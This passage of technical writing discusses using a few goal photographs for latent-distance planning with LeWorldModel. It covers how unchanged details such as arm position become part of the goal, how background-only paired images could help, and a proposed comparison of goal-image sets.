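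However, a few photographs provide limited information. Five images can differ along at most four latent directions, while LeWorldModel's latent has 192 dimensions. Anything the user happens to keep the same also becomes part of the goal, so if the arm is in the same position in every photograph, the cost will penalize any other position. A new cloth may also shift the latent in different directions depending on where the block is, as the curved latents in Push-T suggest.

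The user could also photograph one finished arrangement several times, changing only the cloth or the lamp. These images would show directly which differences to ignore, like ConfigWM's paired images but on a far smaller scale. They could be used to fit M_q or train an adapter on frozen features, though they would give little information about cloths and lamps the user hadn't tried.

No published study of latent-distance planning appears to have tested whether several goal images with different backgrounds work better than one. A fair test would also include several goal images with the same background, because averaging more images could improve the goal latent even if the backgrounds didn't help identify what is irrelevant.
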